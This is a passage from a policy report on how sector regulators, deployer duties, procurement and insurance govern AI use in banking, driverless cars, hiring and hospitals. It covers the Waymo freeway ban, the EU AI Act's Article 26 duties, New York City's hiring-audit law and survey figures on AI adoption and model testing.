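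An employer could do something similar with a CV scorer by comparing recruits' scores with how well they later perform in the job. Few employers have as much data or as many statisticians as a bank, and no regulator asks them for the results.

### Gaps in the new US guidance

The agencies weakened the system in some respects when they replaced SR 11-7. The revised guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, though they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. The guidance also excludes generative AI and agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly.

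The exclusion is understandable because the method works best for models that produce estimates. A language model that summarises loan files does not make a numerical prediction that the bank can later check against an outcome. But banks understood this technology least, and the exclusion left them with the least guidance on it. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, objects that bankers must now work out for themselves how to handle AI agents. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, which could lead to further measures.

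Supervisors kept asking questions in the meantime. By June, examiners had begun to raise AI in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In November the OCC published a framework for its own examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's new term for AI.

The OCC (2026) suggests judging an AI system by the consequences of failure, its freedom to act and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced it is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. This is a sensible way to rank uses, and it would work in other sectors. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists what a bank might document before deployment and after a material change, including the data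 a system may use, the actions it may take and when a person must step in. But the law firm notes that the framework creates no enforceable requirements.

An examiner who finds a poorly controlled agent would therefore have to show that it breaks a law or makes the bank unsafe. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop other recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks. Bank supervisors have traditionally relied on such criticism long before considering a fine, so advice that isn't backed by it may have little effect on a bank that wants to move fast.

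### The Australian regulator's findings

Australia's financial regulator, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), has taken a firmer line. In late 2025 it examined how a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees used AI. These firms were already trying AI in loan applications, insurance claims and fraud detection. In April 2026 APRA wrote to the whole industry about the weaknesses it had found (APRA, 2026).

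Some firms depended heavily on one provider for many uses. Few had tested how they would leave or replace a critical provider. Contracts often lacked specific terms on audits, model updates and notice of incidents. AI also came built into ordinary software, and firms could not always see which model it ran on or what data the developer had used. Boards relied too much on vendors' presentations.

APRA also found that firms checked AI at fixed points and on samples, although a model's behaviour can change between checks. Many internal auditors lacked the skills to examine AI. APRA now expects firms to map their whole AI supply chain, including their suppliers' suppliers, and to monitor systems continuously according to their importance. It has threatened enforcement against firms that fail to manage the risks.

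These findings come from the largest firms in a closely supervised industry, so smaller organisations will probably do worse. They also show a limit of regulating AI through the organisations that adopt it. APRA can require a bank to ask for notice of model updates, but one Australian bank may have little influence over an AI laboratory with customers around the world. If APRA insists that every bank obtain the same terms, the laboratory has more reason to agree. APRA also plans to engage with AI suppliers directly.

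### When many banks rely on a few developers

Each bank can validate its models carefully and the banking system can still be fragile. Suppose 100 banks each use a model with a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given year. Whether they use separate models or the same one, the expected number of banks affected is the same:

100 × 0.01 = 1

Suppose 100 banks each use an AI model that has a 1% chance of a fault in a given year. If the models are separate and fail independently, the chance that ten or more banks have a fault in the same year is less than one in ten million. If the banks all use the same model, there is a 1% chance that all 100 have a fault at once. A supervisor who examined any one bank would find the same 1% risk in both cases, so only someone who looks across the whole sector can see the difference.

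The real British figures are less extreme, but firms still appear to rely heavily on a few suppliers. About 100 firms completed the latest survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Third parties provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article on the results. Three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships reported. Only 24% of firms said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about safety.

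In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the three largest suppliers made up 44% of the model providers that firms named, compared with 73% of the cloud providers. These figures may understate concentration, since two software vendors can sell different products that run on the same laboratory's model.

Firms that use the same model can also make the same mistake at the same time, even when the software has no fault. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in November that agents at different institutions might respond alike to similar information and so amplify market swings, as Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports. This is still mostly a future risk. In the survey, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than 10% expected to let agents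 carry out trades within a year.

Britain has had principles on model risk for banks since 2023. Breeden and Woods, two deputy governors of the Bank of England, told the Chancellor that these principles apply to any technology but deliberately include factors relevant to AI. They also reported industry concern about the growing use of third-party models. Better validation by each bank will not remove the risk that many banks depend on the same model. Supervisors could instead require banks to report which underlying models they use, count how many rely on each, and run exercises in which a popular model fails or its developer withdraws it. British and EU law also lets financial authorities oversee certain critical technology suppliers directly, which addresses the risk closer to its source.

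A rule that forces banks to keep a second supplier would also have drawbacks. Banks would have to test both models, and the second may be worse. A tested fallback is hardly worthwhile for a tool that drafts emails, because staff can write their own for a few days, but it is worth paying for when the tool checks payments for fraud.

### Permits and crash reports for driverless cars

No US federal agency approves driving software before it goes on the road. Carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) then investigates defects and can order recalls. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving, whether or not the software was at fault.

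Crash reports are more reliable than reports of faulty medical software because a crash is hard to overlook. But they still miss dangerous driving that happens to hurt nobody. For example, a car that enters a construction zone and stops just short of a worker may not lead to a crash report.

States control who may operate self-driving cars. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and deployment. Each permit covers particular conditions, such as types of road and weather, and a company needs permission to add new ones. The DMV can therefore let a company start with easy streets and demand more evidence before allowing harder ones.

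The DMV used this power in November 2026. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November. In another incident, a driver on Highway 280 filmed a Waymo car trying to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV found an imminent hazard to public safety because Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective action. Waymo replied that the construction zone incident had caused no collisions or injuries.

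The ban took effect on 11 November, six days after the first incident. It covers both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026), so Waymo cannot continue on freeways by calling the trips tests. Its cars may still use city streets. Waymo then voluntarily stopped freeway rides elsewhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

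The same month, Waymo published an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). This is strong evidence that the cars are safer on average where Waymo runs them. Waymo made the comparison itself, and the result depends heavily on which human drivers count as comparable, but outsiders can check the crashes against the federal reports.

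An average can hide a problem on one type of road. Suppose human drivers covering the same miles would have had 100 injury crashes, 95 on city streets and 5 on freeways. If Waymo's cars had 8 on streets and 10 on freeways, the total would still be 82% lower:

1 − (8 + 10) ÷ 100 = 82%

In this invented case, the cars would be twice as dangerous as human drivers on freeways. Waymo's real freeway record may be much better, but we can't tell from the overall figure. We also can't learn much from it about deaths. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have about three in 270 million miles, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

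The ban shows that Waymo's cars repeatedly failed in one situation and that earlier corrections had not worked, not that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. It was the second halt to freeway rides in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A regulator that waited for injuries in a construction zone would have better statistics, but workers would be hurt. But the ban may put some passengers back in cars with human drivers, who crash more often. It is therefore a good temporary measure, and the DMV should lift it once Waymo has shown that its cars reliably recognise closures.

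Waymo also has to correct vehicles already in service. By 30 November it had issued two safety recalls, one still without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). A software recall often means updating the whole fleet. Until an update exists, a permit restriction is more useful because it can keep the cars out of the situation they cannot handle.

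### The strengths and limits of sector regulators

Sector regulators know what a good result looks like. An FDA reviewer can ask how many cancers a program misses, and a bank examiner can ask how many borrowers defaulted. The AI Office has no comparable measure for a general-purpose model. Sector regulators can also use powers that existed before the AI did, and those powers can be narrow. California removed freeways from Waymo's permit and left the rest of the service running, whereas recalling a general-purpose model is much less targeted.

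Licences work best when the regulator learns enough from how a product is used to know when to change them. Regulation of driverless cars comes closest to this, since companies must report crashes and the state can act on the reports within days. Medical regulators have a stricter approval process but weaker information about what happens after approval. Banks collect excellent data on repayments, but mostly for their own use.

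These strengths depend on a clear use and a firm that the regulator already supervises. If the same language model drafts radiology reports, summarises loan files and answers drivers' questions, three regulators may each find problems caused by the same fault. None of them can normally order the laboratory to correct the model for everyone. In the EU, they could alert the AI Office, which can order that correction. The United States has no federal body with equivalent powers over general-purpose models.

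Other uses have no sector regulator. The CV scorer in the hiring example is not a medical device when a hospital uses it, and a bank examiner has little reason to look at it when a bank does. A general chatbot may discuss a person's chest pains, debts and dismissal from work in one conversation, but no single sector regulator is responsible for all that advice. A law that relied entirely on sector regulators would leave these uses to general rules on discrimination, consumer protection and data.

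Regulators also need people who can test AI, and they compete with the companies they supervise to hire them. In early 2025, US federal job cuts affected staff who reviewed AI devices at the FDA and oversaw automated driving at NHTSA. Smaller agencies have an even harder task. State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group gave them a common set of questions, documents and risk tiers in September.

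A common guide helps examiners ask the right questions, but someone still needs the expertise to judge the answers. Governments could employ a shared team of technical specialists to test models for several regulators. The FDA would still decide how many missed cancers are too many, and the DMV which roads are safe enough, but neither would need to hire its own experts on language models.

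## Placing duties on adopting organisations

No sector regulator is likely to examine how a retailer uses a tool that scores CVs, so applicants depend on the general duties the law places on the retailer. The retailer controls how it uses the tool, but a regulator may not know which of a country's many employers use AI.

### What the AI Act will require

Article 26 of the AI Act lists the duties of an organisation that uses a high-risk system. The European Parliament and Council postponed these duties in the Omnibus, to December 2027 for hiring tools, but left the article's text unchanged. For the retail chain, the main duties would work as follows:

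| Duty | What the retail chain would have to do |
|---|---|
| Follow the instructions for use | Not shortlist managers with a tool whose instructions limit it to warehouse jobs |
| Assign competent oversight | Give named people the training, authority and support to question a score and overrule it |
| Control input data | Make sure that the data it feeds in are relevant and representative, for example by uploading whole CVs and not just the first page |
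| Monitor the system | Watch for problems, tell the software firm about them, stop using the tool if it appears to endanger people's rights, and report serious incidents |
| Keep logs | Store the automatic records under its control for at least six months |
| Inform workers | Tell staff and their representatives before using such a tool on them, for instance to choose whom to promote |
| Inform affected people | Tell applicants that a high-risk system helps to decide on their applications |

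Applicants can also ask for an explanation of the tool's role in a decision that seriously affects them. The notice and the explanation would help rejected applicants who would otherwise not know that a tool had scored them. An inspector can check the notice by applying for a job.

Oversight is much harder to check. The chain can show an inspector the name and training certificate of the person it appointed, but studies of human oversight give reasons to doubt that appointing someone is enough. The duty to follow instructions is only as useful as the instructions, which the software firm writes. Six months of logs may not reveal a pattern if the chain hires only a handful of managers each year.

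Article 26 also does not explicitly require deployers to test whether the tool treats groups differently. The Omnibus gives deployers the same limited permission that builders have to use sensitive data to look for bias, but the European Parliament and Council added that this creates no obligation to do so. A retailer could therefore comply with every row of the table without ever comparing groups' rejection rates.

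### Who must assess effects on fundamental rights

Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services for all the listed uses except critical infrastructure. It also covers any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

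A public hospital that bought the CV scorer would therefore need an assessment, while the retail chain would not, although the tool could harm applicants to both in the same way. A bank would need one for its lending model but not for its hiring tool. The legislators evidently wanted to spare most private employers the work, but unfair hiring is just as serious at a private company.

The assessment has to describe how the organisation will use the system, for how long and how often. It also has to cover which groups the system may affect, what harm it could do to them, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The organisation sends the results to the national authority and updates the assessment when circumstances change. The organisation can reuse an earlier assessment or one by the system's builder.

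Under the Omnibus, the AI Office must produce a questionnaire for this purpose, including through an automated tool, and organisations can copy in relevant parts of the impact assessment they already do under data protection law. This is sensible for a small council that would otherwise describe the same system twice, but it also makes the questionnaire easier to complete without examining the system.

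Nearly everything in the assessment is a description or a forecast. The hospital could write that the tool might disadvantage older applicants and that a manager will review the scores, without anyone finding out whether either statement is true. A better questionnaire would require the hospital to report the share of applicants from each age group that the tool recommended in a trial, and again six months after the hospital began using it.

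The penalties are also uneven. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of Article 26 but none for skipping the rights assessment, so each country must decide how to penalise organisations that skip it.

### What became of the AI literacy duty

The AI Act's literacy duty has applied since February 2025 and covers AI at every level of risk. It originally required organisations to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. In November 2025 the EU began considering an amendment that would have replaced this duty, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*.

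The final version keeps the weaker duty to support staff in learning about AI, taking into account what they already know and the people they use the system on. Organisations must make an effort but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an obligation of means and distinguishes it from a purely voluntary model. The European Parliament and Council justified the change mainly by citing the burden on smaller firms. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

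A retailer could probably meet the new duty with a short course for its recruiters. Little is lost, because nobody had defined a "sufficient" level of understanding and an inspector could hardly have measured it. The duty to give oversight of high-risk systems to competent people remains. It is the more useful of the two because it concerns the people who can stop a bad decision.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

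Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers and employment agencies from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and they have given the required notices (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023). The employer must also publish a summary of the audit on its website. The law does not bind the vendors that build most of these tools.

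The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool advances 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women. The ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. As a rule of thumb, US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although it could face a claim under other discrimination laws. The audit does not cover age or disability.

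For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices as a job applicant might. They checked 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers verified the students' findings and wrote to employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

| Employers | Number checked | Published an audit | Posted a notice |
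|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send after someone applies. Most of the employers came from a list of firms that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may not apply to shops or warehouses.

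### Why a missing audit is hard to interpret

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces a person's judgement, so the data do not show that about 95% of employers broke the law. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

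Each employer judges for itself whether the law applies. Two retailers could use the same CV scorer with the same cut-off, and one could decide that the law does not apply because its recruiters give more weight to experience. Outsiders cannot see how much weight recruiters gave a score. Of the 26 firms that answered the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. The employer may have no such tool, not know about the law, have decided its tool is exempt, or still be looking for an auditor. It may also have published the audit somewhere hard to find, or decided to keep it secret.

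A simple calculation shows how much depends on the missing figure. Assume that all 14 employers with New York vacancies and a published audit really needed one:

compliance rate = 14 ÷ (267 × share of employers with a covered tool)

If 10% of employers used a covered tool, about half of those employers complied, but if 50% used one, only about a tenth did. Nobody knows which percentage is closer to actual use, so the study cannot establish how many employers broke the law or whether the law reduced discrimination.

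The published audits probably also give too favourable a picture of the tools. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fail to meet that threshold. The auditors also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

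Keeping a bad audit secret can make financial sense for an employer. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. If the employer puts its chance of being caught at 1%, the expected fine is at most about $5,500 a year. Publishing a ratio of 0.7 could help an applicant win a lawsuit that costs the employer far more.

### How the city enforced the law

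The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. In a December 2025 audit, the Comptroller called this enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city department relied mainly on complaints, but few reached it. When the auditors called the city's general helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never got to the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. The city had not investigated why it received so few complaints.

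The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as auditor independence and data quality. The department had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. Neither review covered employers that had published nothing.

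The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. Those were the most important recommendations, because better handling of complaints does little for applicants who don't know they have grounds to complain.

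The city has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes an agency with more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Automated decision-making is among its priorities. The commissioner can issue subpoenas, so the agency could demand records from employers that have published nothing, which the students could not do.

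The city could make this easier by amending the law to require every employer above a certain size to declare each year whether it uses software to score or rank applicants, however much weight it gives the result. An employer that hid its use of such software would then be making a false statement, which is easier to prove than how much a recruiter relied on a score. Vendors could also give the city a list of their customers there.

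### Colorado's repeated delays

Colorado passed a broader law, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It covered AI used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, healthcare and other important matters, and required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Most deployers would also have had to run a risk-management programme, complete yearly impact assessments and, where feasible, let people appeal to a human reviewer.

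None of these duties ever took effect:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Colorado enacts SB 24-205, to start in February 2026 |
| August 2025 | Legislators postpone the start to 30 June 2026 |
| April 2026 | xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenges the law in court |
| 14 May 2026 | Colorado repeals the law and replaces it with SB 26-189 |
| 6 October 2026 | The attorney general publishes revised draft rules for the new law |
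| 1 January 2027 | The new law is due to start |

The replacement is narrower (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a shift of focus from the technology to its outcomes. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement is suspended because of xAI's lawsuit. But Zweifel-Keegan, writing six weeks later, still treats 1 January as the deadline, so organisations in Colorado should prepare for it.

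At a hearing on 26 October, business groups were still asking for more time. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months after the final rules, or for duties that start in stages. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objected that this promise does not bind future enforcement and gives businesses nothing definite to plan around. The complaint is reasonable because the final rules will appear shortly before the law takes effect, though Colorado businesses have known since 2024 that some duties of this kind were coming.

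The Chamber also wants Colorado to narrow a presumption about when a tool materially influences a decision. New York's experience is a reason to keep the presumption strong, because employers would then have to explain why their tools were exempt. Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, asked for stronger rules at the same hearing.

A law on AI in important decisions affects banks, landlords, hospitals and employers, many of which have lobbyists, whereas a law on frontier models affects a few laboratories. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports objections from technology, banking and other industries. The people a law on decisions would protect are scattered, and most do not know that it would protect them. Colorado is imperfect evidence for this explanation, since its first law also placed duties on developers, and a developer brought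 the lawsuit.

Narrower duties may survive more easily. New York City's law, which covers only employment, came into force after two delays. Connecticut's duty is smaller still. According to Mills, since October 2026 employers there that file the legally required notice of mass layoffs must state whether AI was involved. This adds one line to a form that employers already send to the state, and officials can see at once if that line is blank.

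### Conditions in public contracts

A government can impose conditions on its own agencies and suppliers without inspecting every organisation. The buyer writes the conditions into the contract and can refuse to pay if the supplier breaks them. A city buying software that scores CVs could demand test results for applicants like its own, access to logs, notice before the underlying model changes, and the right to end the contract without a penalty if error rates rise above an agreed figure. A vendor that builds these features for the city may well include them in the version it sells to retailers.

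In April 2025 the White House budget office told US federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, train the people who operate it and offer those affected a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and had to stop using any system that did not comply by then, unless they got a waiver. A companion memo covered contract terms. In the EU, public buyers can use voluntary model contract clauses, which the Commission updated in March 2025. There is a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others.

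Purchasing conditions depend on the buyer's priorities. The US Defense Department used its position as a customer to demand fewer restrictions from Anthropic, and another agency could choose a cheap tool over a tested one. The conditions also work only if the government knows what AI it has. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that New York City relies on agencies to declare their own AI tools. A tool that arrives as an update to existing software may never go through a purchasing decision.

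### Insurance terms

An insurer can charge an organisation more, or refuse to cover it, if it uses AI carelessly. Suppose a retailer pays €100,000 a year for liability insurance, and its insurer offers a 15% discount to firms that test their hiring tools annually. If the test costs €8,000, the retailer saves €7,000 a year by doing it, so it has a reason to test even if no public official inspects it.

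Some insurers have begun to withdraw cover for AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. An organisation whose policy includes such an exclusion bears the loss itself. This gives a large company a strong reason to be careful, but a small one may go bankrupt and leave its victims without compensation. Other insurers sell specific cover. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. They offer this cover through Armilla, a start-up that assesses the tool first.

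Insurers care about harm only if it leads to claims. Suppose a tool wrongly rejects 200 applicants, each of whom loses €5,000, and 1% of them bring a successful claim:

total harm = 200 × €5,000 = €1 million

insured loss = 200 × 0.01 × €5,000 = €10,000

Leaving legal costs aside, the insurer has no reason to offer a discount of more than €10,000 for a safeguard that would prevent €1 million of harm. Insurance is therefore better suited to accidents that victims notice, such as a chatbot promising customers refunds they are not owed, than to unfair decisions that stay hidden. Rules that require organisations to tell people about AI decisions would make insurance work better, because more of the people harmed could make a claim.

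### National authorities and the number of deployers

The European Parliament and Council left the supervision of almost all adopting organisations to the member states' national authorities. The AI Office will supervise adopting organisations only in certain cases, mainly when they belong to the same corporate group that built both the AI system and its underlying model.

Many of these states missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of their required single contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The number has probably risen since, and some states may have chosen an authority without completing the notification. But a notification only establishes whom to contact, and an authority without technical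 staff could repeat New York City's experience.

Some duties on deployers already need enforcing. Since 2 August 2026, a shop that uses AI cameras to read customers' emotions and choose advertisements for them has had to tell customers it does this, as 高 explains. Deployers got no transition period for these transparency duties. In a country without a working authority, a customer who sees no notice may have nobody to complain to.

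Delays at the market surveillance authority can also hold up other public bodies. Under the Omnibus, an equality body that wants an employer's AI Act documents asks this authority, which must obtain them from the employer or the software firm if necessary. If the authority is not ready, the equality body keeps its powers under discrimination law but loses the easiest way to get the technical evidence.

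Even a well-run authority could visit each organisation only rarely. In the earlier invented example, 20,000 employers used hiring tools. An authority with 20 inspectors, each making 50 visits a year, would reach each employer once every 20 years. Many of these employers would be small firms with no lawyer or data specialist. An inspector might also find that an employer had completed its paperwork but had no evidence that anyone had tested the tool.

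An authority could check more employers with the same staff by drawing a random sample from the software firms' customer lists and asking each employer for one result, such as the tool's selection rates by sex and age. It would then visit only the employers that reported unusual figures or could not produce any. Data protection law limits which characteristics employers may record, so the authority would have to decide early which figures it can lawfully request. It would also need to tell employers before December 2027, so that they can start keeping the right records when the duties begin.

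## Checking whether organisations can carry out the checks

Besides keeping records, an employer must be able to test its tool, notice when the tool is wrong and stop using it. Most business surveys count the organisations that use AI but do not cover these abilities. Since 2023, however, US hospitals have reported how many of their AI models they test on their own patients. Experiments with doctors also show how often people who supervise AI accept its mistakes.

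### What counts as using AI

In 2025, 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI, up from 13.5% in 2024, according to Eurostat (Cyprus Mail, *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement*, 2025). National rates ranged from 5% in Romania to 42% in Denmark (The Brussels Times, *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*). The US rate was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026).

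The EU and US agencies count different things, although their rates look alike. In the table, the German figures come from *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026), and the EU figure for large firms comes from Inzonex's *EU AI adoption by enterprise size*.

| | Eurostat | US Census Bureau |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses covered | At least ten employees, outside finance | Employers of all sizes |
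| What counts as use | Using at least one AI technology, such as text analysis | Using AI in any business function in the past two weeks |
| All businesses covered | 20% (2025) | 17–20% (December 2025 to May 2026) |
| Small firms | 23% of German firms with 10 to 49 employees (2025) | Under 20% of firms with up to four employees |
| Large firms | 57% in Germany (2025); 41% across the EU (2024) | 37% of firms with at least 250 employees |

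Eurostat's figure leaves out finance, so it misses banks that use AI to decide who gets a loan, a use the AI Act lists as high-risk. In the US, 34% of finance and insurance firms used AI, compared with about 14% of retailers.

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses only about AI used "in producing goods or services". A retailer that used AI to sift CVs could truthfully have answered no. The wording then changed, so any comparison of answers from before and after the change partly reflects the new wording.

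The averages also understate how many people work at firms that use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which draws on a more detailed Census Bureau survey, reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function around the end of 2025, but those firms employed 32% of workers. An authority that starts with large employers will therefore reach more people per visit.

None of these rates shows what a firm does with AI. A shop that drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that uses AI to rank job applicants. The detailed survey is more useful because it asks about 15 business functions, including human resources. New York City could use a local figure for AI use in human resources to estimate how many employers its hiring law might cover. The figure would be a rough upper limit, since it would include firms that use AI only to write job advertisements.

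### Use that managers may not know about

An employer cannot test a tool if it does not know that its staff use it. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 23% of firms had workers who used AI in their tasks, compared with the 18% that used it in a business function. At least 5% of firms therefore had workers using AI without any use at the level of the firm. Those firms made up more than a fifth of all the firms whose workers used AI:

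(23 − 18) ÷ 23 ≈ 22%

The true share is probably higher, because some firms used AI in a business function even though their workers did not use it in their own tasks.

Managers may also miss some use entirely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) states that about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work in November 2025. In the Census Bureau's survey, the firms that reported any use by their workers also employed 41% of the workforce. If both figures were exact and covered the same people, everyone at those firms would have to be using AI. More likely, some people use it at firms whose managers believe nobody does. The two surveys cover different populations, so comparing them cannot show how common this is.

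Informal use may be allowed. The owner of a small shop, for example, may be happy for staff to write letters with a chatbot and have no policy on it. Neither survey measures how many workers broke a rule, and workers who have broken one have a reason not to admit it. A ban can therefore reduce reported use more than actual use.

Suppose the retail chain in the hiring example has a good policy for its CV scorer, but a recruiter with 300 applications to read pastes them into a personal chatbot account. The chain has no logs of this and has not tested the chatbot, and the applicants are not told. An inspector would not discover any of this by reading the policy. The chain could check its network records for traffic to AI services, but these would miss AI use on a recruiter's own phone. An anonymous staff survey would probably reveal more, especially if the chain asked which tasks people found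 too slow without AI and then provided an approved tool for them.

### How many hospitals test their models

The best-known figures on testing come from a study by Nong and colleagues, published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. They analysed the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, which covers predictive models that calculate, for example, a patient's risk of falling or returning to hospital. According to McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, about 65% of the 2,425 hospitals in the sample used such models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias.

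Other papers sometimes misreport these percentages. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* applies them to all 2,425 hospitals, although a third of those used no models. Some of the 56% of users not counted as checking for bias probably did check some of their models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same survey and found almost identical figures, 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias, for hospitals that had tested most or all of their models. Another 17% had tested some or a few models for accuracy, and 29% had done so for bias.

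Chang and colleagues also report that testing had become more common by the 2024 survey. The table gives the share of hospitals using predictive AI that had tested most or all of their models.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 71% | 44% | 57% |
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
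| Urban | 65% | 75% | 47% | 61% |
| Rural | 57% | 60% | 37% | 50% |
| Government-owned | 55% | 53% | 35% | 43% |
| For-profit | 85% | 83% | 85% | 83% |

The average improved mainly because hospitals in larger systems did more testing. The gap between them and independent hospitals grew from 22 to 35 percentage points for testing accuracy, and from 16 to 31 for testing bias. Only 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, so their figures come from fewer than 200 hospitals. Small changes in those figures may be chance, but the wider gap is too large to dismiss that way.

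Hospitals reported these figures themselves. About half of those invited responded in 2024, and Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to represent hospitals that did not. Weighting by size or location cannot correct for hospitals that did not respond because they had done no testing. The survey was meant for the person who knew most about each hospital's information technology, yet 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it had tested them for bias. The matching figures from for-profit hospitals may also mean that a few head offices answered for many hospitals.

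### Why poorer hospitals test less

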